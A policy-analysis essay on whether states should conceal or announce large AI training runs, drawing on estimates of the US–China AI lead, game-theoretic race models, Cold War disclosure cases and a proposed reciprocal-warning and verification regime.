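The value of concealment depends heavily on how much a state can do before its rival catches up. Anthropic gives two main reasons why a lead in AI could matter more than a lead in an ordinary technology. The first is that a state can put new software to military use in weeks, whereas weapons often take years to build and deploy. Anthropic's example is Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, China could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure. The second reason is that AI can help develop the next AI model, so a leader with more compute can run more experiments, find better methods and pull further ahead.

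Current measurements suggest that the main followers trail by less than a year. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found DeepSeek V4 about 8 months behind the American frontier. CAISI used a statistical method from school testing to estimate the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together. According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 was level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI included private tests, which are harder for developers to prepare for. On a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but on a private test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44% against 78%.

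The gap also depends on the skill being measured. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the leading American models in a test of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, the best models became able to run any code they chose on the target in about 20 of 41 tasks, while K3 never did. K3 did, however, complete the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts.

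These cyber results are probably a better guide than website programming to the lead a defence ministry would care about, and the cyber gap has narrowed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open-weight model of June 2026, which anyone can download and run, trailed the cyber frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. Mozilla put the general gap for Chinese open-weight models at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The trend could reverse. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chip technology and a crackdown on distillation.

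The falling cost of running models also erodes a lead. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year. At Epoch AI's rate, a follower that reaches a capability eight months late pays less than a fifth of what the leader first paid to use it, so it may be able to use the capability much more widely. These estimates don't show what a follower would pay to train a model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that open models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

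These estimates all concern released models, and a secret lead might last longer. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese progress into the part that comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and the part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and help from American models. If the leader kept its best model secret, followers could neither distil it nor use it in their own research. The gap between released models may therefore understate how far behind followers would fall.

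Anthropic predicts that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it cut off illicit chips and illicit access to models. It cites an analysis in which Huawei's output of computing power is 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The forecast assumes that the policies Anthropic recommends would work, and nobody has yet observed a lead of that size under them. Most of the lead would come from better enforcement and tighter control over access to models, neither of which requires anyone to hide a training run.

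A long lead may still not be decisive. The United States had the only atomic bombs in the world for four years, during which the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. In the same collection as Mueller, James Fearon argues that even AGI would not let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. A first strike would have to destroy almost all of the rival's weapons, nobody could test it realistically beforehand, and the defender could use decoys or move its forces unpredictably. Fearon's argument doesn't rule out large gains in espionage, cyberattack and economic power. Those gains are good reasons to want an eight-month head start, but not to treat it as decisive. If AI sharply accelerated AI research, eight months might be worth more than it is now, and past gaps would be a poor guide.

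### If the winner loses control

In the argument so far, a state that wins the head start can use it safely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) adds the possibility that it cannot. The paper models a race between two states to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all economically relevant fields. Each state chooses to race or to pause. Pausing removes the risk of losing control of the system but slows the state down. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, with terrible consequences for both states.

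The model measures everything against a safe win, which is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − V, where V is the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (the winner takes everything). Loss of control costs each state L. (The paper uses W and C, but W already stands for the value of a warning.) With V = 1, a state that races and wins gets an average of

0.85 − 0.15L.

This becomes negative once L exceeds about 5.7. Even certain victory would then be worth less than nothing.

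States should stop racing well before that point if their rival also stops. Suppose two states are level and fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to about 82%, but its prize then carries the risk. Racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15L), so pausing, worth 0.5, is better if L is above about 1.6. If the rival is already racing, a state that pauses cuts its chance of winning to 18% and still faces most of the danger, so pausing is better only if L is above about 8.9.

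The paper's formulas also cover unequal rivals. The table shows the smallest L at which each state would pause when V = 1 and the frontrunner's lead gives it an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| | Level rivals | Frontrunner | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pauses if the other pauses** | 1.6 | any L | 3.6 |
| **Pauses even if the other races** | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues describe four "worlds" that follow from such thresholds. When L = 1, evenly matched rivals both race ("preemption"). When L = 5, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, so the outcome depends on trust. When L = 10, each rival pauses whatever the other does ("safe harmony"). In the fourth world, "subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. This happens when L = 2 and the frontrunner has the lead shown in the table.

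For a state considering a secret run, the model first lowers the value of a head start. With L = 3, a risky win is worth 40% of a safe one. If the value of the head start in the small model shrinks in the same proportion, from 10 to 4, the break-even detection probability falls from 0.40 to 0.25, so a state facing a 30% chance of discovery would declare its run. The reduction applies only if the head start itself adds danger, for instance because the state hurries to preserve it. If the state would train the same AI system just as carelessly in the open, the danger doesn't affect the choice.

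Suspicion also makes restraint much harder to sustain. An evenly matched rival will pause once L reaches 1.6 if it trusts the other state to pause, but only once L reaches 8.9 if it is convinced that the other state is racing in secret. A state that can hide its training runs may therefore be unable to benefit from a pause it sincerely wants.

Some forms of secrecy might still help. With L = 2, a laggard races if it knows it is behind, but would pause if it believed it was level and trusted the other to pause. A frontrunner could therefore make its rival more willing to pause by hiding the size of its lead. Roussel and colleagues also expect that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a moratorium easier to sustain, but they do not model this. Their model does include uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and doubling that uncertainty lowers the threshold for mutual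 pausing between level rivals from 1.6 to about 0.8. Concealing a breakthrough might preserve some of that uncertainty, whereas OpenAI's release of o1 showed competitors that its approach worked. These arguments support keeping results secret, but not hiding a run during an agreed pause.

Roussel and colleagues assume the 15% risk, basing it loosely on surveys of AI researchers. In practice, governments' choices depend on how large they believe L to be. Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly believe L is large, and cite as evidence public statements, polls, new safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked. Two of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

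Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about a race that has already begun. If a catastrophe would harm both states equally, whoever causes it, the harm reduces the payoffs from moving first and from waiting by the same amount, so it doesn't affect a state's choice between them. Greater harm therefore deters neither side and only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", in which states deploy a system even though their expected payoff is negative.

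The two models differ on what a state gains by holding back while its rival continues. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses still has some chance of finishing first with a safe system, and a high enough L makes that chance worth taking. In Tan's model, the follower gets almost nothing if the leader succeeds and suffers the same disaster if the leader fails, so it has no reason to wait. A government that sees the race as Tan does would have just as much reason to hide its work, however dangerous it believed that work to be. Tan suggests making developers liable for the harm they cause, or sharing the winner's gains with the loser. Both remedies would be difficult to apply to a project that the other side could not confirm existed.

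## The case for announcing without a deal

A state can announce a training run without asking its rival for anything in return. In the small model this looks like a poor choice, because announcing has a payoff of −2 and concealing has a payoff of 1. Announcing is better if the benefit of openness rises from 1 to more than 4, or if it exceeds 1 and the rival doesn't react.

Governments have sought benefits of this kind from weapons. According to H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, the political scientist Brendan Green attributes the nuclear arms race of the 1970s to the benefits a military advantage could bring: stronger deterrence, leverage in a crisis, reassured allies and long-term pressure on an opponent's resources. Most of these gains depend on other governments knowing about the advantage. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls that Henry Kissinger described deterrence as the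 product of capability, will and the adversary's belief in both. On this account, a capability has no deterrent effect if the adversary does not know it exists.

A state might announce a very large AI training run to make a rival more cautious in a dispute, or to persuade it that catching up would cost too much. It might also want investors and allies to see its strength. In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a planned investment of $500 billion over four years, at the White House alongside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The event advertised American computing power to anyone deciding where to build data centres or whose technology to buy.

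A company's announcement can have similar effects. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research finding that Chinese military researchers saw a sign of American state power in AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go.

A state may also want to reassure its rival, which can conflict with deterring it. A government deters a rival by stressing what its AI can do, but reassurance requires convincing the rival that the government won't use that same AI against it.

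### Green and Long's theory

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on Earth in response to a nuclear attack, but keeps it secret, so it deters nobody. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the film to introduce a dilemma that real governments face with "clandestine capabilities", which can't deter an adversary who doesn't know about them but may stop working once the adversary finds out. Unlike a tank, a cyber weapon that exploits a software flaw may be useless once the enemy learns of it and repairs the flaw.

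Keeping such a weapon secret preserves its value in war but gives up its political influence. The government could claim to have the weapon without giving details, but the adversary may not believe it. A demonstration would be more convincing but would help the adversary find a countermeasure.

Most scholars had concluded that states have little reason to reveal secret military capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that disclosure can benefit states that compete for years without fighting. In a major war, a state would use the weapon rather than reveal it. In a crisis, disclosure might make the adversary back down, but unless the state secures a lasting settlement, the adversary can fix its weakness and reopen the dispute two years later. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, sees more use for disclosure in a crisis than they do, for example as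 a substitute for military action.

*Conceal or Reveal?* predicts that a state's choice to conceal or reveal a capability depends on whether the state could duplicate it by other means and on how quickly and effectively the adversary could respond. A state that could duplicate the capability loses less if the adversary counters it.

| | Adversary could counter it easily | Adversary would struggle to counter it |
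|---|---|---|
| **State has no substitute** | Conceal | Mixed: depends on how long a countermeasure would take |
| **State has other means** | Mixed: depends on what the state would lose | Reveal |

Green and Long place an alleged American programme called CANOPY WING in the top left. According to East German intelligence sources, it could disrupt Soviet command systems, and the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weakness fairly easily. The bottom right may explain why the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet military communications after the Soviets shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defences were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

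### Tracking Soviet submarines

Green and Long test their theory on American efforts to find Soviet submarines armed with nuclear missiles. In the 1960s these efforts offered the United States warning of a major war that it could hardly get any other way. American officials also thought that the Soviet Union could soon fix the weakness that exposed its submarines. Both conditions favoured secrecy, and the United States kept quiet.

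The secret got out through John Walker, who spied for the Soviet Union while serving in the US Navy. Long explains in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast, that the Soviet Union then radically changed its submarine programme. It built missiles with a much longer range so that the submarines could stay near home, where other forces could protect them.

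By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of its tracking ability, and its admirals spoke about it openly to Congress. Officials had become confident that Soviet industry would struggle to build quiet submarines no matter what it learned. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviet Union that American military and industrial strength was too great to overcome.

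The timing of secrecy and disclosure fits the theory, but whether the disclosure worked is less clear. Long considers it fairly effective, but CNA's *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that American statements since 1970 had already implied that the navy would hunt these submarines, so Soviet leaders may have learned little about American intentions from the disclosure. American confidence may also have been misplaced, because according to the political scientist Owen Cote, the truly quiet nuclear submarines that the Soviet Union developed in the mid-1980s posed a decisive new challenge to the US Navy.

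In the theory, the main risk of disclosure is that the rival develops a countermeasure. David Allison and Stephen Herzog, replying to Green and Long in *Correspondence* (2020), pointed to the risk that the technology spreads. A countermeasure takes away the state's advantage, whereas copying the technology gives the rival the same capability. A state could therefore lose by revealing a technology that its rival can copy, even if the state has plenty of substitutes for it and the rival has no defence against it.

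Holmes points out that a state can reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviet Union know that the aircraft were effective while allegedly feeding it false technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter them.

### Disclosure meant to provoke a reaction

Green and Long see a rival's countermeasures mainly as a drawback, but Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, argues that a state may want to provoke them. A standard weapons programme is public from the start, and a classified one delays the rival's response. In Mahnken's selective disclosure, a state reveals a capability in order to provoke a response, preferably one that is expensive for the rival and does the state little harm.

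The state could even display an abandoned technology and hope that its rival wastes resources pursuing it. A common example of a costly response is the MiG-25 interceptor, which by many accounts the Soviet Union developed partly to stop the XB-70, an American supersonic bomber that never entered service. An article in War on the Rocks also counts the unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft among the successes of this approach.

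Mahnken says a government should consider how much the rival thinks the capability matters and how the rival's bureaucracy tends to react. It should also estimate how fast the rival could counter the capability, how much effort that would take, and how soon the government itself could take the next step. These judgments require detailed knowledge of the rival, and Mahnken concedes that the United States understands China and Russia less well than it understood the Soviet Union late in the Cold War.

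Selective disclosure seems less suited to AI. A rival that builds air defences against a bomber that never enters service has wasted much of its money, but one that builds a data centre in response to exaggerated news about AI can still train models there. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* models a related danger, in which a warning leads the rival to pursue the technology. Mahnken also suggests hinting at capabilities that may not exist, but a government caught bluffing would find it harder to reassure anyone later.

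### What a state might reveal about a training run

Green and Long do not discuss AI training, so applying their two conditions to it is an inference. The result depends on what the state would disclose.

A state can announce the existence and size of a training run without making the run useless, because the chips keep working when a rival knows about them. The rival could still try to sabotage the run or build more computing power of its own. The case for announcing is therefore stronger when the state has several large data centres, because it could move the work if saboteurs damaged one, and when the rival is short of chips, because it might need years to match them. A state with only one large site has more to lose by announcing, especially if the rival could attack the site within weeks.

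Training methods are riskier to reveal. DeepSeek quickly followed OpenAI's o1 even though OpenAI had not published its method. Allison and Herzog raised this danger, and it would remain even if there were substitutes for the method.

The software flaws that a model discovers fit Green and Long's definition best, because a rival that learns of a flaw can repair it. As Holmes's distinction suggests, a state could announce that its model finds such flaws without listing them, though the rival might then search its own software more carefully.

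### Could a superintelligence project stay hidden?

A state gives up less by announcing a project that its rival would discover anyway. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that an American project to build superintelligence would probably be impossible to hide from China. China could monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' activity. Secrets leaked even from the Manhattan Project, and spies might also steal the finished model. Even if secrecy prevented theft, a rival that could not keep pace by stealing the research might attack the project.

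This argument has been used to support a verified agreement not to build superintelligence, but it could also support announcing without one. In the small model, a state that is certain to be found out loses 20 by concealing its training run and only 2 by declaring it.

Their strongest evidence that the project would be hard to hide concerns its buildings. With current methods, it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. They acknowledge that hiding the project would become easier if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

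But a visible building doesn't necessarily reveal a secret training run. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be distinguishable from most civilian AI development, partly because of its scale, but companies also use their largest sites to train commercial models. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping superintelligence training apart from the computers that run military AI, to protect military secrets during verification. A state intent on concealment would instead mix its secret training with ordinary commercial work.

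China would also have to realise that the project was close to success. Satellite images cannot show this, because it depends on the project's results. China could learn those results by stealing the finished model, but perhaps too late.

Suppose a rival has a 95% chance of noticing the site, a 60% chance of then recognising the secret run, and a 60% chance of then grasping its importance in time. The combined chance is 34%, below the small model's break-even point of 40%. Perfect satellite coverage would raise it to 36%. Adding an independent 20% chance that a spy reports the run in time would raise the combined chance from 34% to 47%, so the state would do better to announce. The figures are invented, but Katzke and Futerman's conclusion probably depends more on leaks than on the visibility of the buildings.

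### The missile gap

A rival that cannot see a project has to guess its size, and may guess far too high. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik in 1957, many Americans feared it would soon have far more of these missiles than the United States. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 by the early 1960s. Soviet secrecy made the figure hard to check, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by claiming one factory had produced 250 missiles in a year.

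American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. In August 1960 a single Corona satellite mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25, though the true number was probably about four. By then, John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president on the "missile gap" and, in March 1961, had asked Congress to speed up American missile programmes.

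Missing information explains only part of the American build-up, since the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles long after it had learned the truth. The fear came from Khrushchev's boasts as well as Soviet silence. Still, the case shows how damaging a rival's mistaken guess can be.

One reason a rival might treat silence as bad news is what economists call unravelling. Suppose states could prove the size of their AI projects at no cost and all wanted to look harmless. The state with the smallest project would disclose it to avoid suspicion, then the state with the next smallest, until only the largest project remained secret. Unravelling did not happen in the Soviet case because Khrushchev wanted to look stronger than he was. An honest announcement might have calmed Americans, but it would have revealed how far behind the Soviet Union was.

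In October 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, US Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric said publicly that American forces could absorb a surprise attack and still hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. The speech was meant to deter Khrushchev and reassure allies. It also exposed Khrushchev's bluff, which some historians think contributed to his decision to put missiles in Cuba the following year.

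### Why a bare announcement may not reassure

A rival that knows the size of a project may still fear what the state will do with the result. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, models this as a signalling game. The leading state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but the rival must decide whether to attack based only on the leading state's signal. If the rival does not attack, the leading state gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

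Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side loses 20 in a war and the rival loses 100 if the other side dominates it. An aggressive leader gains 50 from domination, a restrained leader gains nothing from it, and peace is worth 0 to everyone. The rival attacks if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20%, because its average loss from waiting would then be greater than its loss from war.

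The rival learns nothing from a bare promise of restraint in this game, because both kinds of leader would make it. An aggressive leader gets 50 if the rival believes the promise and loses 20 if the rival attacks. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for statements like this, which don't directly change anyone's payoff.

Requiring a leader to take a fixed loss to send the signal doesn't help either. A restrained leader would accept a loss of up to 20 to avoid war. An aggressive one would accept up to 70, because it would avoid the war and also gain 50 from domination. Any loss large enough to deter an aggressive leader would therefore deter a restrained one too.

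A penalty for breaking the promise works better. If the leader would lose at least 50 in reputation or forfeited assets by dominating its rival, even an aggressive leader has no reason to do so. The rival still doesn't know which kind of leader it faces, but it doesn't need to. The signal would reveal the leader's type only if the penalty were at least 70 and an aggressive leader feared leaving its advantage unused at least as much as it feared war.

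A large enough penalty would be hard to find. A state with such an advantage might no longer care much about its reputation abroad, and its voters might not punish it for breaking a promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest suggest, speculatively, that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over. It could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

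Leaders also change. A penalty of 50 would not deter a successor who valued domination at 80, and the rival would attack if it thought the chance of such a successor was above 20%.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will gain one, and whether it would use it for domination. If the rival gives each a 60% chance, assuming the previous ones hold, the combined chance is 21.6%, just above the threshold for attack. They think sustained diplomacy provides some evidence of intentions, even though assurances are easy to give. If diplomacy lowered the rival's estimate of the chance that the United States would use its advantage for domination to 50%, the combined chance would fall to 18% and the rival would not attack.

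However, a reassuring measure can also suggest that a threatening capability is close. Patell and Guest give the example of new oversight rules for secret weapons derived from AI. Announcing a giant training run could have the same effect. If the announcement led the rival to put the chance of a decisive American advantage at 80% instead of 60%, the combined chance would be 24%, and the rival would attack even though it had become less suspicious of American intentions.

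## The case for reciprocal warning

If only one state announces its training runs, it gives its rival information and receives none. Under reciprocal warning, each state gives notice only if the other does. In August 2026, Daley, a professor and the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, described such an arrangement between the United States and China.

Daley calls warning a weaker bargain than a cap on capability, but a useful one. Both states keep developing AI without having to limit how capable their models become. Each gives up the chance to surprise the other, and in return it can plan its response to the other's work instead of improvising after discovering it.

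### How warning differs from a cap

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until development could proceed safely. According to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), a regime of this kind would need states to prohibit training above a compute threshold, move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track chip production, and restrict research that lets developers do more with less compute. Daley's arrangement would instead allow a training run of any size, as long as the state declared it and accepted monitoring.

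Warning lets the leading state keep working, so states might find it easier to accept than a pause, even though an undeclared run could still surprise the leader. In Gan's model, a follower that cheats can overtake a leader that pauses. A leader that keeps working is much safer, because the follower initially gets about 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and this help fades as the gap closes. The leader stays ahead if it devotes just 0.86% of its compute to improving its models, compared with 50% at full speed.

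A weakness of reciprocal warning, under the same model, is that governments would have less reason to pay for inspectors and record-keeping than they would in a pause. Countries in the model pay for monitoring only up to the amount they gain from cooperating. A pause lowers the risk of catastrophe and saves the cost of development, while a warning arrangement saves no development costs and lowers the risk only to the extent that surprise was causing it.

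Some supporters of a cap see exchanging information as a step towards one. Barnett recommends that the United States and China tell each other where their major data centres are and how capable their internal models have become. This would help each judge how close the other is to a dangerous system and lay the diplomatic groundwork for verified limits. A government that opposes limits might distrust a warning arrangement because it could lead to them.

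### Daley's reference case

Daley works through a deliberately demanding version of the arrangement:

1. The two governments agree on a threshold, which is an amount of computation performed on specified types of chip.
2. Each state declares any training run above the threshold before it begins. A run that the state has not declared, or that nobody monitors, is a breach.
3. National laws require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records, which show whether anyone has altered them.
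4. A technical secretariat, governed jointly by the two states, receives narrowly specified records or reports of chip use. It compares them with chip inventories and other monitoring.
5. If the evidence suggests a breach, the secretariat requests managed access, a form of inspection in which the host can shield secrets that have no bearing on the question.
6. The states agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one. Daley's examples include closer inspection and the loss of access to each other's markets.

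Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and an American company plans a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP lasting 100 days. If its chips achieve 40% of their top speed, the company needs about 87,000 H100-equivalents. The United States declares the run, and the secretariat checks that the records account for roughly that many chips. If the inventory lists 120,000 at the site, the secretariat can ask what the other 33,000 were used for.

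Undeclared runs need to be detected quickly. Daley points out that a regime that finds one only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". The reference case would therefore need evidence from chips during training and a quick way to challenge suspicious activity. It would also need help from other countries that host chips and cloud services, which Daley leaves out to keep the example simple.

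Rival states already exchange much simpler notices, such as missile launch notifications, without a secretariat of this kind. Daley wants more checking because a state could easily omit an AI training run from its declarations. The drawback is that fear of espionage and demands for inspection can intensify each other.

### An earlier "heads up"

The idea of telling a rival about large training runs goes back at least to 2022. It arose in a discussion of what a state could do if strong evidence suggested that a rival could probably deploy advanced AI within two years. The state could accept this, negotiate an agreement before deployment, or threaten sanctions, sabotage or force.

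An agreement would cover safety and what the rival could use its AI for, but the other state would want proof that the rival was complying. One suggestion is a "heads up" before big experiments and training runs, and a stricter version would require the other side's approval. Another proposal, modeled on nuclear weapon locks that require two people to act together, would let each state block certain uses of the other's computers.

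In that proposal, advance notice was one way of checking a much broader promise about the use of AI. Daley proposes a bargain over the notice alone, so the two governments don't have to agree on what AI should be for. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments that would develop frontier AI. The partnership could assure adversaries outside it that it had no secret clusters or training runs.

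### Three conditions

The small model has a counterpart for each of Daley's three conditions for reciprocal warning: development continues, a small lead does not create a lasting monopoly, and the disadvantages of counter-mobilisation outweigh the benefits of concealment.

Being warned has value, W, only while the rival keeps developing AI, because a state has nothing to learn from a rival that has stopped training models. Continued development also makes the loss of future warnings a credible punishment. But the model requires more than Daley does, because at a 30% chance of detection, the states must expect their arrangement to last about eleven rounds. Two governments could expect decades of AI development and still doubt that their agreement would survive the next crisis over Taiwan.

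The prospect of a lasting monopoly raises G, the gain from an undetected head start. Suppose only states that declare their runs receive warnings, the warnings are worth 4, and the chance of detection is 30%. Declaring is then better as long as G is below about 11.4. G has been 10 so far, so even a modest increase in the expected value of a lead would lead the state to hide its runs.

Let E be the state's loss from emergency counter-mobilisation if its rival discovers a secret run. The state declares a run only if E exceeds 30 when it gets no warnings in return, but this threshold falls to about 17 when it gets warnings worth 4. Reciprocity can therefore make up for a milder reaction, because a state that conceals a run also misses out on useful information. If a cheating state keeps receiving warnings until its rival catches it, this advantage disappears and E must again exceed 30.

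How much a small lead matters also affects whether sharing information makes a race safer. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states that trade safety for speed. The faster state is more likely to win, but if the winner has neglected safety, it may cause a disaster that harms both. A parameter, m, determines how much a small lead raises a state's chance of winning. On a scale where capability runs from 0 to 1.44, a state whose performance is 0.1 better than its rival's has a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20.

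If both states know each other's capabilities, they compete less when those capabilities are far apart and cut corners on safety when they are nearly equal. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this openness is safer overall than each state knowing only its own capability, except when small leads are highly decisive. In one example with strong enmity between the states, openness becomes more dangerous at about m = 6. Daley's condition about lasting monopolies may therefore matter for safety as well as for willingness to join. However, the states in the model know each other's capabilities exactly, and a declaration of planned compute would reveal much less.

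### The leader's objection

The leader in the small model concealed its runs because it had little to learn from a laggard. Daley accepts that this reasoning holds for any state that expects a durable and decisive lead.

American critics of arms control make a related argument. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress that AI could greatly amplify a state's power. Their publisher, the National Institute for Public Policy, also argues that China knows it is behind in foundation models and advanced hardware, and would gain by slowing everyone else while it sped up. This objection is stronger against a cap than against warning, because warning doesn't slow anyone by itself. But a state that is behind could still use a warning to decide when to attempt sabotage or start a crash programme.

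The objection matters in practice because American models are some months ahead of Chinese ones, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that states' incentives to sign an agreement may be sensitive to the size of that lead. A lead of that size could still be temporary, and Daley thinks warning is most plausible when neither side can be sure a lead will last.

### What might bring a leader in

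Even a clear leader might lose the race or suffer a catastrophe while winning it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, therefore argue that a leader with an 80% chance of winning might still join a comprehensive agreement, enforced partly through devices attached to AI chips. In their model, an agreement is worth 1 to each side, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. With their main example's values of 1.5 for winning safely and 10% for the risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to this leader, so it would refuse. It would join if the risk were above about 17%, or if winning safely were worth less than about 1.39.

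Those figures are for an agreement that removes the risk altogether, which reciprocal warning could not do because both sides would continue to develop AI. If the risk were 20%, racing would be worth 0.96 to the leader. The leader would accept an agreement that removed the risk, which would be worth 1, but refuse one that only halved it, which would be worth 0.9. The result thus gives only limited support to reciprocal warning.

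Uncertainty about who leads might also help. In the small model, warnings are worth 4 to a follower but only 1 to a leader, and a state declares only if it expects them to be worth at least 3. A state that doesn't know its position would declare only if it thought it had at least a two-thirds chance of being behind, and two states with the same evidence couldn't both think that. If warnings were worth 6 to a follower, a 40% chance would be enough, so two states that each thought they had an even chance of being behind would both join. But their declarations might then reveal who was ahead, and the leader could leave.

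Emery-Xu and colleagues offer some support for the value of uncertainty. They find that states take no more risk, and often less, when none knows any state's capability, including its own, than when each knows only its own. A state that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether cutting corners would be worthwhile. But this result concerns how carefully states race and doesn't show that uncertain states would agree to warn each other.

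A leader could also join under threat from its rival. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which an American system can do almost all remote work and the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China threatens war, and the United States agrees to monitoring that applies mostly to itself. In the small model, a leader that values warnings at 1 would declare its runs once its expected loss from the reaction to a discovered secret run exceeded about 27. But this works only if the threat applies mainly to concealed runs. In the scenario, China objects to the development itself and wants proof that it is slowing, so a warning would not satisfy China.

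#### Side payments

If threats are too dangerous, the follower could offer concessions instead. Aarne and Petrie suggest that these could make an agreement attractive enough for the leader to join. In the small model, the follower gains enough from mutual declaration to cover the leader's loss only if warnings are worth at least 5 to the follower, not 4.

Any such deal has to last beyond the first payment. *The IAEA Solution* examines payments in the opposite direction, from a leader to a laggard that agrees not to race. The laggard may not believe that the leader will keep paying. Sharing technology instead keeps the laggard able to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. When the rewards for being ahead are high, such a bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that wanted warnings could similarly make a concession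 each time the leader declared a training run, and stop making concessions if the declarations stopped. It would still need a way to detect runs that the leader did not declare.

Sharing the benefits of AI is a more familiar incentive, but it seems better suited to states that are not at the frontier. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes it mainly as a way to attract those states, although some researchers think leading states might welcome it because it could help them gain market share.

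#### Chip exports

The United States could offer China better access to American chips in return for information about Chinese training runs. Because the chips would go to China, the laggard, they would not directly compensate the United States, the leader, for declaring its own runs. They might do so indirectly if China agreed to reveal more about its runs than it learned about American ones.

This trade looked plausible in August 2025. Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) reported that China wanted looser controls as part of a broader deal. Fortune (2025) reported that President Trump had allowed Nvidia and AMD to sell advanced AI chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. His administration was therefore willing to bargain over the controls, though it asked for money rather than information about training.

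By May 2026 China seemed less interested. According to Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026), the US trade representative said the two sides had not discussed chip export controls at their summit, and China had recently restricted imports of American chips. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) linked China's reduced urgency to its push for technological self-sufficiency. The two governments agreed to resume talks on AI, so they could discuss warning without first settling their dispute over chips.

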